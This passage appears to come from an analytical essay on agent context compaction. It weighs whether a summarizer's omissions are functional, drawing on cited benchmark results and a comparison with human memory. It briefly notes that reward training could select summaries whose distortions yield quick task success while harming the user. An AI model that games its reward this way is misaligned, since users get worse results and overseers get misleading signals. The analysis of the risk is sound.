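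A prompted summary can do much better. After Min and colleagues used harmful compactions to revise the prompt, the agent completed 84.7% of the AppWorld tasks, about the same as with its full history. The summary's omissions no longer had a measurable effect on success, which resembles result E more than result A. Before the revision, 151 of the 197 compactions they tested lengthened the rest of the task, usually by a few steps, so an omission can waste time even when the agent succeeds.

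Reward training is the most likely of the four to give an omission a history of selection, although Li and colleagues found that it made summaries longer. A distortion that leads to quick success could also have such a history and still harm the user.

The constraint store improves selectivity where ordinary summaries are weakest, but only for the instructions it records. It would help with Ruth's missing condition but not with the claim that old-backup is a complete copy. Catching that claim requires a check against the record, like the one in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. But that method relies on the task instruction staying in view, and the paper doesn't test it on conversations in which the user adds instructions later.

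### Would human memory pass?

Someone might object that these conditions are too strict, because human memory would fail some of them. The witness who remembers a blue car as green doesn't suffer for her mistake, so her error fails the feedback condition. The court may have no record to check her memory against, in which case it fails the setting condition too. Nobody has shown that such errors persist because they helped our ancestors, so the history condition is unproven.

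These points are all true, but they don't make the conditions unfair to software. A court has no reason to accept the witness's mistake just because updating her memory helps her elsewhere. Similarly, the details a summarizer loses may be dispensable in coding tasks with a fixed goal but needed in Ruth's shared drive. *CompAct-Bench* also found that compaction did different amounts of harm in web searches and coding, so anyone who claims that a loss is functional has to specify the setting.

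There is also a reason to be stricter with software, which is that a developer can replace a compactor, while the court has to work around the memory the witness has. If we tolerate an error in people because they can't avoid it, we need a different reason to tolerate it in a program that could be built to avoid it.

### Isn't it enough that the compactor works?

Engineers mostly don't need a theory of function to choose between two compactors. They can run both on the same tasks and keep the one that does better. They can ignore the history condition altogether, because a compactor that works well is worth using whether its omissions arose from selection, intention or luck.

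Whether a compactor works depends on the agent and the measure of success. In Salle and colleagues' tests, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the summarizer did not clearly hurt Claude Opus 4.6, but it cut GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score from 0.38 to 0.18. An engineer who had tested only the first agent would have concluded that the cheaper summarizer worked. To meet the benefit condition, she would also have to specify which agent it works for.

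She also can't learn what to change from a success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks with either of two compactors. One drops old snapshots that would have confused the agent, while the other drops test results it needed. Restoring the test results would help the agent, but restoring the snapshots would hurt it. She can only find out which compactor to change by running an experiment that restores the missing details.

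How a loss arose can affect what a developer has to do to repair it. If a summarizer drops users' conditions because its prompt never mentioned them, adding a line to the prompt may be enough. If training rewarded it for dropping them, the same line may work for a while and then lose its effect in the next round of training, unless the developer also changes the reward.
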